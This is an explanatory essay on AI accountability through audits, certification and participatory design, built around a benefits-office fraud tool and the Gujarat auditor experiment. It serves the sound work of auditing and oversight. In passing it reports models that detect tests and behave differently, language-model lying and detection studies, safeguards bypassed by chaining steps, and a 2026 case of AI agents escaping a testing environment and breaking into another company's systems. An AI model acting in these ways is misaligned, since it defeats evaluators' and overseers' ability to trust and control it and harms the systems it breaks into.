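# Third-party audits, ethical certification and participatory design for AI accountability

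## What audits, certificates and participation are meant to do

Third-party audits, ethical certification and participatory design are three ways to hold organisations accountable for the AI systems they build or use. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the system's maker and user examines the system against stated criteria. In certification, an outside body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The certification is "ethical" when the standard concerns matters such as fairness or privacy. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help make decisions about it.

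Audits, certification and participatory design are all older than the AI systems people now apply them to, and proposals for outside review of AI have multiplied. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, describes proposals for independent audits of particular uses of AI, certification of models by outside bodies, government approval of systems before release, and assessors working inside AI companies. The Center, a US advocacy group, supports the general aim but warns that a badly designed arrangement could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Judging whether an arrangement protects people requires an idea of its purpose, and the purpose usually given is accountability.

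### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which somebody can hold an actor to account. A company that speaks candidly about the risks of its products may have the virtue without the mechanism, and an outsider can check whether the mechanism exists.

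Most of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

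An arrangement that lacks any part of Bovens's definition is weaker than accountability. An organisation that publishes information is transparent, but no particular forum has to scrutinise what it publishes. If the forum cannot ask questions, the organisation only presents its own account. The obligation to give an account can be informal or even self-imposed, and Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example, so a company that invites an auditor in can still meet the definition even if no law required it to.

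Scholars have argued most about the consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagreed, though he preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish can still win redress for a citizen. In his view, the possibility of a penalty is what counts, whether or not anyone imposes it. The penalty also need not come from the body that finds the fault. Audit offices, for example, can usually expose waste but not stop it, so parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency.

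Bovens was writing about European public bodies. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI as a chain of steps. Someone delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation, a responsible party responds, the two sides discuss the response, and the forum judges and imposes a sanction. Kun is blunter than Bovens in saying that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also adds a last step, in which the developer changes the system, because he sees punishment only as a way to improve future conduct. In practice, the actor has to be the organisation behind the AI system, since a model cannot pay a fine or lose a contract, though Kun sometimes treats the system itself as the actor.

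### A benefits office and its fraud-detection tool

Suppose a city benefits office buys a tool that scores every claim for the risk of fraud. Staff suspend payment on claims that score above a cut-off while they investigate. One claimant goes six weeks without her rent money, and the investigators find no fraud. When she complains, the office blames the vendor's score, and the vendor replies that the office chose the cut-off. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The claimant also cannot know whether her case was a fluke or one of hundreds.

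An auditor could find that out by setting a criterion (say, that the tool must not flag honest claimants from one ethnic group much more often than those from another), obtaining the office's records and measuring the difference. The city council or a court would then have evidence of a pattern, which no single claimant could have gathered. But the auditor cannot order the office to switch the tool off. And an auditor who looks only for ethnic disparities may pass a tool that wrongly flags everybody who has recently moved house.

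Some faults also lie between organisations. In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so an auditor checking each one separately could have passed both. The interviews concerned many kinds of documents, not fraud scores, but a benefits office that matches claims against tax and housing records runs the same risk.

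A certificate would help earlier, when a benefits office buys the tool. Few offices have staff who can test a scoring model. If an outside body has certified the vendor's product, the office can make the certificate a condition of the contract and need not repeat the examination. But a certificate may cover only part of a product. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the safety of the cord gives no assurance about the heating element. A certificate for the fraud tool might likewise cover the vendor's software but not the cut-off that the office chose, and it would not give the claimant anyone to question.

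In a participatory process, claimants and caseworkers would help decide whether to buy the tool, which records to feed it, and what must happen before a payment stops. They might know that seasonal workers' incomes fluctuate in ways that look like fraud, which the vendor and an auditor are unlikely to guess. Bovens does not count participation as accountability, because participants give their views before the decision, whereas an actor accounts for its conduct afterwards, and consultation alone brings no justification, judgement or consequences. Critics also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation collects people's time and approval but changes nothing. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a survey of 131 participatory AI projects, therefore counts a project only if documents show a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, though how much influence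 they get varies widely.

The boundary is not fixed, however. If the same claimants keep the right to summon the office again, question it and suspend the tool, they become a forum in Bovens's sense. They could also choose the auditor's criteria, and the city could write the auditor's findings into the vendor's contract. The three mechanisms supply different parts of the accountability relation, so a council that adopts one will usually need another.

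### Kinds of review

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) sorts reviews by who carries them out. A first-party review is done by the organisation that provides the product or is itself under review. A second-party review is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A third-party review is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A vendor that tests its own fraud tool is doing first-party review, and so is a consultant whom the vendor hires and controls. A benefits office that tries out the tool before signing a contract is doing second-party review.

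Researchers who audit algorithms often use the same terms differently, because they classify audits by whether the auditor has a contract with the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on audits under European AI law, defines second-party audits as those done by the developer's contractors and third-party audits as those done by auditors who have no contract with the developer. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction but call the auditors internal and external. The table applies all three sets of terms to the fraud tool.

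| Who reviews the tool | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant whom the vendor hires and controls | first-party | second-party | internal |
| An audit firm that the vendor pays but does not control | third-party | second-party | internal |
| A consumer group acting for users, with no contract | second-party | third-party | external |
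| A university team with no contract | third-party | third-party | external |

So a vendor that advertises a "third-party audit" may be correct under only one of the two usages. Of the two, the ISO/IEC usage fits the definition of a third-party audit as independent of both maker and user. But it leaves open whether a firm can stay independent of a client who pays it, and the other usage exists because of that doubt. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to use "independent auditors", and Birhane and colleagues class even these as internal.

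Conformity assessment is the broadest term for these activities. It covers any procedure for showing that something meets stated requirements, whether the maker or an outsider carries it out. An evaluation tests what a system does, for example by running ten thousand old claims through the fraud tool and counting the false alarms. It produces a number, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. An audit includes that judgment. The auditor gathers evidence, which may include evaluations, records and interviews, and judges how far it meets criteria set beforehand.

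Certification comes after the examination. According to SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a maker's attestation that its own product meets the requirements is a declaration, and an independent body's attestation is a certification. Neither is in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Carnahan and Phelps would reserve declarations for cases where the risk is low, or where the authorities can punish the maker or take bad products off the market.

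Accreditation is a check on the certifiers. An accreditation body assesses whether certifiers, laboratories and inspectors are competent and impartial, and formally recognises those that are. It does not examine the AI systems they assess, such as a fraud tool. The chain of checks ends with the accreditation bodies, which, according to Carnahan and Phelps, attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, though their peers may also assess them.

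AI researchers usually use the word "audit" broadly. Birhane and colleagues apply it to any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, as long as its purpose is accountability. They include assessments by in-house teams that are separate enough from the builders. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets a narrower test for external audits, requiring the auditor to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, because otherwise the people relying on the audit do not know what to do with it.

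### Where the three mechanisms came from

Algorithm audits owe more to civil-rights research than to accounting. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces them to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers measured discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. Residents collected much of the data themselves, and some groups then discussed the results with the organisations they had studied. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went in person to ask about homes. The audits showed how widespread discrimination against Black tenants and buyers was, and they influenced federal policy.

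Researchers later switched from live testers to written applications. In a well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varied the signals of race, and found that employers called Black applicants back markedly less often. The method gave researchers more control and a larger scale, but it excluded the affected communities from the work and covered only part of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 such hiring studies, of which just 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although much further discrimination occurred after the callback.

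Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed turning the method on internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, an airline booking system whose owner, American Airlines, ranked its own flights first. In 1984 US regulators made such systems disclose their ranking rules to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because even experts cannot predict what complex code will do without running it on real data. They described five designs for an audit:

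- reading the code
- surveying users
- sending automated queries
- creating fake accounts
- recruiting people to act as testers

They thought the last the most promising, partly because automated methods risked breaking US computer-crime law.

Moving the method to algorithms also changed its target. The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was and cared little about any single landlord. Someone who audits a search engine is investigating one company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected that company to fight back.

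Certification developed around manufactured products, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary began as a small set of terms for certifying them. A certifier can test samples of a product and then check that later batches match. In management-system certification, which came later, the certifier examines how an organisation runs itself, for instance how it controls quality (ISO 9001) or protects information (ISO 27001). A developer with this kind of certificate has shown that it has certain procedures and follows them, but not that a given model behaves well. Product certification is poorly suited to software that changes every few weeks, which is one reason some writers want ethical review to be continuous.

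Mushkani traces participatory design to campaigns for democracy at work, whose members treated the design of technology as a matter of power and negotiation. In the best-known early projects, in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers worked with trade unions on the computers that employers were bringing into factories and offices. Unlike those workers, benefit claimants usually have no union to bargain for them.

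### Finding faults and having to act on them

Any of these mechanisms can fail in two ways. The people running it may miss problems because they chose the wrong criteria, saw too little of the system or depended on the organisation they were checking. Or they may find problems that nobody is required to act on. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws on research into audits in other industries, documents the first failure at length: auditees who select and pay their auditors, auditors who struggle to get access, and vague standards of performance. It also notes that audited companies could ignore the results.

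Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalists, regulators, law firms, consultants and civil society. Only some led to the outcomes the auditors wanted, and results such as a product recall, a redesign or a policy change were fairly uncommon. The academic sample came from computing and related conferences and left out economics and sociology, so it may not represent audits in general. Still, the researchers had counted these studies as audits because they aimed at accountability.

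Finding what is wrong and requiring someone to act on it are separate tasks, and doing one well does not make up for doing the other badly. If the city council does not act on an accurate audit of the fraud tool, the claimant is no better off. A council that can suspend the tool but has no evidence about it will either not use that power or use it blindly.

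## Deciding what to examine and what the auditor must see

Before testing the benefits office's fraud tool, an auditor has to decide what to examine, which harms to look for and who might suffer them, what would count as a failure, and what evidence would reveal one. If the auditor overlooks a group of claimants at this stage, even careful testing later will miss harms to that group.

### Model, system or organisation

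The auditor could examine the scoring model alone, the whole system in use, or the office as an organisation. The system includes the cut-off, the caseworkers and the rule that stops a payment. An audit of the office would include how managers chose the cut-off and what they do with complaints. For the claimant who went six weeks without her rent money, the model may be the smallest part of the problem. Its scores could be fairly accurate overall while suspended cases sat in a queue.

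Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it covered and wrong about the whole. They had the developers of the most capable models in mind, and they describe four ways it happens:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-behaved product and misses a riskier one, such as an internal version with wider permissions.
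- **Configuration drift.** The system in use differs from the one in the audit, perhaps because someone relaxed a filter or connected a new tool. The model itself may not have changed at all.
- **Safe parts in an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to fulfil it when other software chains many small steps together.
- **Mismatched security.** A company protects its public interface well but leaves the model's files exposed, and a thief who takes the files can run the model without the safeguards.

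Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis, which is a lot to ask of an audit of one municipal tool. A narrower audit is defensible if its conclusion is equally narrow, so that a report on the vendor's model is not taken as approval of the office's fraud checks. Configuration drift is a problem at any scale, so the auditor should record the exact version examined and the cut-off date.

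### Harms and the people at risk

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes starting from the concerns of the people who will decide on the system, use it or live with its results. Evaluators talk to these people, turn each concern into a "construct", meaning a named property that somebody can observe, and list the evidence it would need. Auditors who start instead from the data they already have tend to measure whatever that data contains.

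In their example, a rail operator wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Whether the tool saves time or creates rework becomes the construct "productivity", and whether it shifts liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability". The evaluators also write down how the system might produce each effect, because that determines where to look. A ranking may sway recruiters merely by putting some applications at the top of the screen, and an auditor who tests only the scores will miss this effect.

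The rail operator is an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues did not test whether their procedure leads to better evaluations. They allow a language model to replace interviews when time is short, but warn that informal workarounds and time pressure usually emerge only in conversation. In the benefits office, the auditor might first hear about seasonal workers' uneven incomes through such conversations.

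### Criteria that a system can fail

"The tool shall treat claimants fairly" is useless as a criterion, because no result would clearly breach it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* defines audit criteria as "verifiable or observable conditions" that a system must meet jointly, and on which an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion. For the fraud tool, with thresholds invented for illustration, they might look like this:

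| Harm | Criterion | Evidence | What the auditor must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants lose income | The tool flags fewer than 1 in 100 honest claims | A random sample of claims whose honesty investigators have checked | The tool's inputs and outputs |
| Seasonal workers suffer more of the errors | Their false-alarm rate is at most 1.5 times that of other claimants | The same test, with enough seasonal workers to compare | Inputs, outputs and employment records |
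| Suspended claimants wait for weeks | Staff review every suspension within five working days | Case logs and interviews | The office's records and staff |
| The tool repeats old prejudices | The vendor can show how it chose past cases for training and checked them for bias | Training records | The vendor's data and documents |

Choosing the evidence at the same time as the criterion exposes problems early. The office has investigated only the claims it found suspicious, so its files do not show which of the others were honest. The auditor may need investigators to check a new random sample of claims, and the budget has to cover that work.

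The criterion audit, the method that the *Framework* proposes, builds a full procedure around conditions of this kind. An independent outsider judges whether a system meets a law or another set of rules, using criteria that anyone can read. The auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and the public must see at least part of the result. The work has five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, for example through a questionnaire or interviews.
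2. The auditee submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, perhaps by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a finding on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may correct factual errors first.
5. The system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

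The auditor can run the tests or verify tests that the auditee has run. The *Framework* prefers verification, partly because it is cheaper when a company has hundreds of algorithms and because auditors may be poor judges of their own testing. But it concedes that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. All six of its writers worked for BABL AI, a company that uses the method commercially to audit hiring tools under New York City law, and they acknowledge that they would profit if audits became more common.

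The method also depends on the rules behind the criteria. If a law requires only a statistic, an auditor who follows it closely may produce a checklist. The BABL AI team therefore added governance criteria, including one requiring the person accountable for bias to have some influence over product changes.

### Audits that comply and still fall short

Weak audit criteria can affect a criminal trial. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. An analyst gives the program a sample from the crime scene, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the mixture. The program returns a likelihood ratio, a number that compares how well the evidence fits two hypotheses, that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture and that it is not.

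A laboratory must test the program before using it on real cases. ASB 018, a standard that an American forensic-science body published in 2020, sets requirements for those tests, and laboratories cite it in court to show that their results are reliable. The tests are not third-party audits, because the laboratories are the software's users, but an outsider who applied ASB 018 would test the program against the same criteria.

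Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a voluntary public repository, all on a program called STRmix. They extracted each relevant requirement in the standard that contained the word "shall", read it as permissively as the wording allowed, and searched each report for a passage that could satisfy it. They then worked out what the standard's drafters wanted audits to achieve at five stages, from scope to reporting, and compared those aims with what the laboratories had done.

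All five audits could pass as compliant, but they fell short of the aims at every stage. Two laboratories tested the program with the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case must estimate. In one of the New York audits, analysts had underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The standard refers to "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write any down, so there was often no pass mark. Maryland's laboratory found that the program missed true contributors in up to 16% of comparisons in some tests, and concluded that it had performed "as expected".

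The most serious omission was that none of the five audits used the failures it observed to limit which kinds of sample the program should be used on. The standard's stated purpose is to establish which kinds the program can handle, and federal courts in at least two cases have excluded results because the sample lay outside the range the laboratory had validated. In some of the audits, the auditors told analysts to be cautious, or assumed that a trained analyst would notice the error, without testing whether analysts notice such errors.

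Jin and colleagues blame the way the requirements are written. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong contributor estimate, and almost any activity would satisfy such wording. Because the two requirements are separate, a laboratory can meet both without measuring how wrong estimates affect accuracy. A criterion that a laboratory could fail might read: "With analysts' own estimates, the program shall implicate a non-contributor in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons on five-person mixtures, or the laboratory shall not use it on them."

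The permissive reading was deliberate, and an accreditor might be stricter. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 100 such reports that Jin and colleagues expected to exist. Two members of the team often testify as expert witnesses in cases of this kind. Still, three of the five audits predate the standard, and if they could comply with it unchanged, it cannot have required much.

### What each level of access allows

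The evidence each criterion requires determines how much access to the system the auditor needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the levels of access that most later work uses.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Measure error rates, compare groups, hunt for harmful outputs | That a rare failure does not exist, or why a failure occurred |
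| Partial, or grey-box: some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Estimate behaviour more precisely and search for failures more efficiently | Whatever depends on the parts that stay closed |
| White-box: full access to parameters and computations | Calculate which inputs will break the model, study its internal workings, retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns | How the developer built the model, or what people do with it |
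| Outside-the-box: documents, data and staff | Trace a fault to the training data or a design decision, see the developer's own test results | What the system does, unless somebody also tests it |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only look for it in collected conversations. A white-box auditor could check whether the model's internal state records that a user has called herself conservative or liberal. If it does not, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to her politics. They admit that methods for reading internal states are imperfect.

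Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. A system's responses to queries are firm evidence about that system, whereas inferences from its code or training data are less conclusive. Black-box tests also cost less and still work after the vendor replaces the model. But Cen and Alur accept that these tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly over how much additional access to grant, and they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

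Researchers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (retraining a model on new examples) as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put its simpler form under grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do. Charnock and colleagues also treat time and information about the model as separate from access to the model itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. They could run existing tests in that time but seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed.

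*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) used simulations to measure how much deeper access improves an audit. Small neural networks served as the auditor in three tasks. The researchers varied how many of a model's internal layers these networks could access, how many queries they could make and how large they were.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** The simulated auditors estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

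In this test, auditors tried to catch a dishonest developer who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the predictions scored 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and extra queries did not help. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.7.

**Detecting lies by language models.** Access to a single internal layer added 0.13 on the same scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored higher (0.92) than auditors with 3,000 transcripts but without the layer (0.90). Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data usually lowered their score on the new kinds.

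The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the simulated auditors learned from labelled examples of cheating and lying that a real auditor would rarely have. The exact figures will not carry over to a benefits office, but the need for access will probably still depend on the criterion. An auditor can compare the fraud model's results for seasonal workers and others almost as well without seeing the model's internals, but needs to see them if they suspect the vendor of doctoring the outputs.

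### How many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor runs 300 honest claims through the fraud tool and it flags none of them. If the tool's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would have produced at least one false alarm. A single false alarm among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

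An upper bound of one per cent may be too high for an office that handles 200,000 honest claims a year, because the office could wrongly stop 2,000 payments and still be within it. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, or two payments a year, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean trials. As Charnock and colleagues point out, rate limits alone can prevent an evaluator who has to use the public version of a product from running that many.

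The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the auditor drew them at random from the claims the tool will handle. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2% of honest claimants, and the tool wrongly flags three in ten of them and nobody else. A random sample of 300 honest claimants would contain about six seasonal workers, and roughly one such sample in six would show no false alarms at all. Six clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39% among seasonal workers. Lowering that bound to 1% takes clean results from 300 seasonal workers, so the people at risk have to be on the list before sampling starts. A convenience sample of claimants with steady salaries would miss the problem, whatever its size.

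Three hundred rewordings of one claim are likewise closer to one trial than to 300. A fraudster probing the tool for weaknesses does not pick claims at random, so a low error rate on ordinary claims is weak evidence of how the tool handles deliberate attacks. Some models can also detect tests and may then behave differently. The crime laboratories' sample sizes therefore look small. Maryland's laboratory used 17 five-person mixtures to test how reliably the program identifies true contributors and rules out everyone else. Even a faultless result on 17 independent mixtures would leave a failure rate of 16% possible, and the report did not explain why 17 was enough.

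The burden of proof also matters. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the fraud tool complies, that presumption stands after ten clean trials, just as it would without any testing. But if the vendor has to show that the error rate is below 1%, ten trials are far too few.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

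Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors see. Training data may contain personal records, which privacy law protects. Some kinds of partial access let an auditor work out a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model that lacks safety training, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

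Most of these risks can be partly reduced without denying auditors the access they need. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run white-box tests on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Alternatively, auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. For confidential documents, Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" reads the files and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues also observe that AI companies regularly recruit from one another, so departing employees may leak more know-how than auditors do.

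The technical remedies are less mature than the legal and physical ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip where an auditor's test can run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have so far done this only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

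Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated. The later simulations concerned models' internal layers, not their code, but they suggest that "always" was wrong. Testing outputs was nearly sufficient for assessing the fairness gap, but useless when a developer faked the outputs. Developers can therefore fairly cite secrecy to refuse access that isn't needed to test a criterion. When access is needed, they can fairly insist on a secure room, but secrecy does not justify leaving the criterion untested.

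In practice, the company being audited often decides what auditors examine and what they can see. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

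Brundage and colleagues recommend a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, and an independent body should settle disputes. If the fraud tool's vendor will not show its training records, the auditor would report that criterion as unmet and give the refusal as the reason.

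## Choosing, paying and licensing the auditor

The auditee usually picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm the next year. This encourages auditors to soften their findings and auditees to look for auditors who will. For example, an auditor who gives a fraud-detection tool a lower rating because its vendor refused access may lose the vendor as a client.

Reputation keeps auditors honest only if the people choosing them want accuracy. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's overview of new American laws, cites the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But when companies choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency may bring in more business, as seems to have happened among environmental auditors in western India.

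### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the court had the regulator recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

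Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for an audit. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

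1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

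Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but the rechecks found that only 56% were. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the particulate limit, where a plant appears compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The rechecks found 19% in that band.

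The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties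 for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group raise it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised when it began.

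### What each remedy leaves untouched

Three of the Gujarat changes are commonly proposed remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest. The other remedies in the table are milder and more common.

| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stops the auditee from shopping for a lenient auditor or threatening to replace one | Side payments, and auditors who lack the right expertise |
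| Payment from a common fund | Separates the fee from the auditee's goodwill | The influence of whoever runs the fund, and fees too low to pay for the work |
| Fixed terms | Limit how long a comfortable relationship can last | The wish to win other clients |
| Cooling-off periods | Keep people from auditing a recent employer, or joining a company they have just audited | Friendships, and jobs after the period ends |
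| Disclosure of financial ties | Lets readers discount a report | The incentive itself |
| Rechecks on a sample | Give a false report a real chance of exposure | Anything on which two honest auditors could disagree |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on one another. Rechecks do little to deter auditors if a reputation for leniency still wins them contracts. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can undo the effect of a generous fee with a bribe.

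Gujarat's rules included both term limits and the threat of decertification, so its experience counts against relying on those measures alone. Financial regulators have also not changed who picks the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not include it. A 2008 settlement made credit-rating agencies collect their fees upfront, but clients could still choose the agency. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

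### What carries over to AI

AI audits have the same conflict of interest, and a city could copy most of the Gujarat package. It could charge the fraud tool's vendor a set fee, draw an auditor from a list, and pay a university to repeat a fifth of the tests. The rechecks are harder to copy than the rest. They worked in Gujarat because two competent teams that sample the same outlet for the same pollutant should get about the same result. The tool's false-alarm rate on a fixed set of claims should be similarly repeatable, if the auditor keeps the exact version tested. But two honest auditors may well disagree about whether a developer's safeguards against a rare disaster are adequate, and accuracy pay would then reward auditors for guessing the checker's opinion.

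Where no agreed measure of safety exists, a client might test the auditor with planted faults instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A city could put a known defect into a test copy of the fraud tool and see whether the auditor finds and reports it. This would test the auditor only on known kinds of fault, but it would not require an agreed single score for safety.

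AI auditing may lack two other conditions that were present in Gujarat. Random assignment assumes that auditors are roughly interchangeable. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and its sample was mostly textile plants. Few organisations can examine the most capable AI models, and an expert in biological weapons may know little about benefit fraud. The Gujarat regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the study it cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An AI audit may have no comparable powers behind it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

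### Auditors that share the auditee's blind spots

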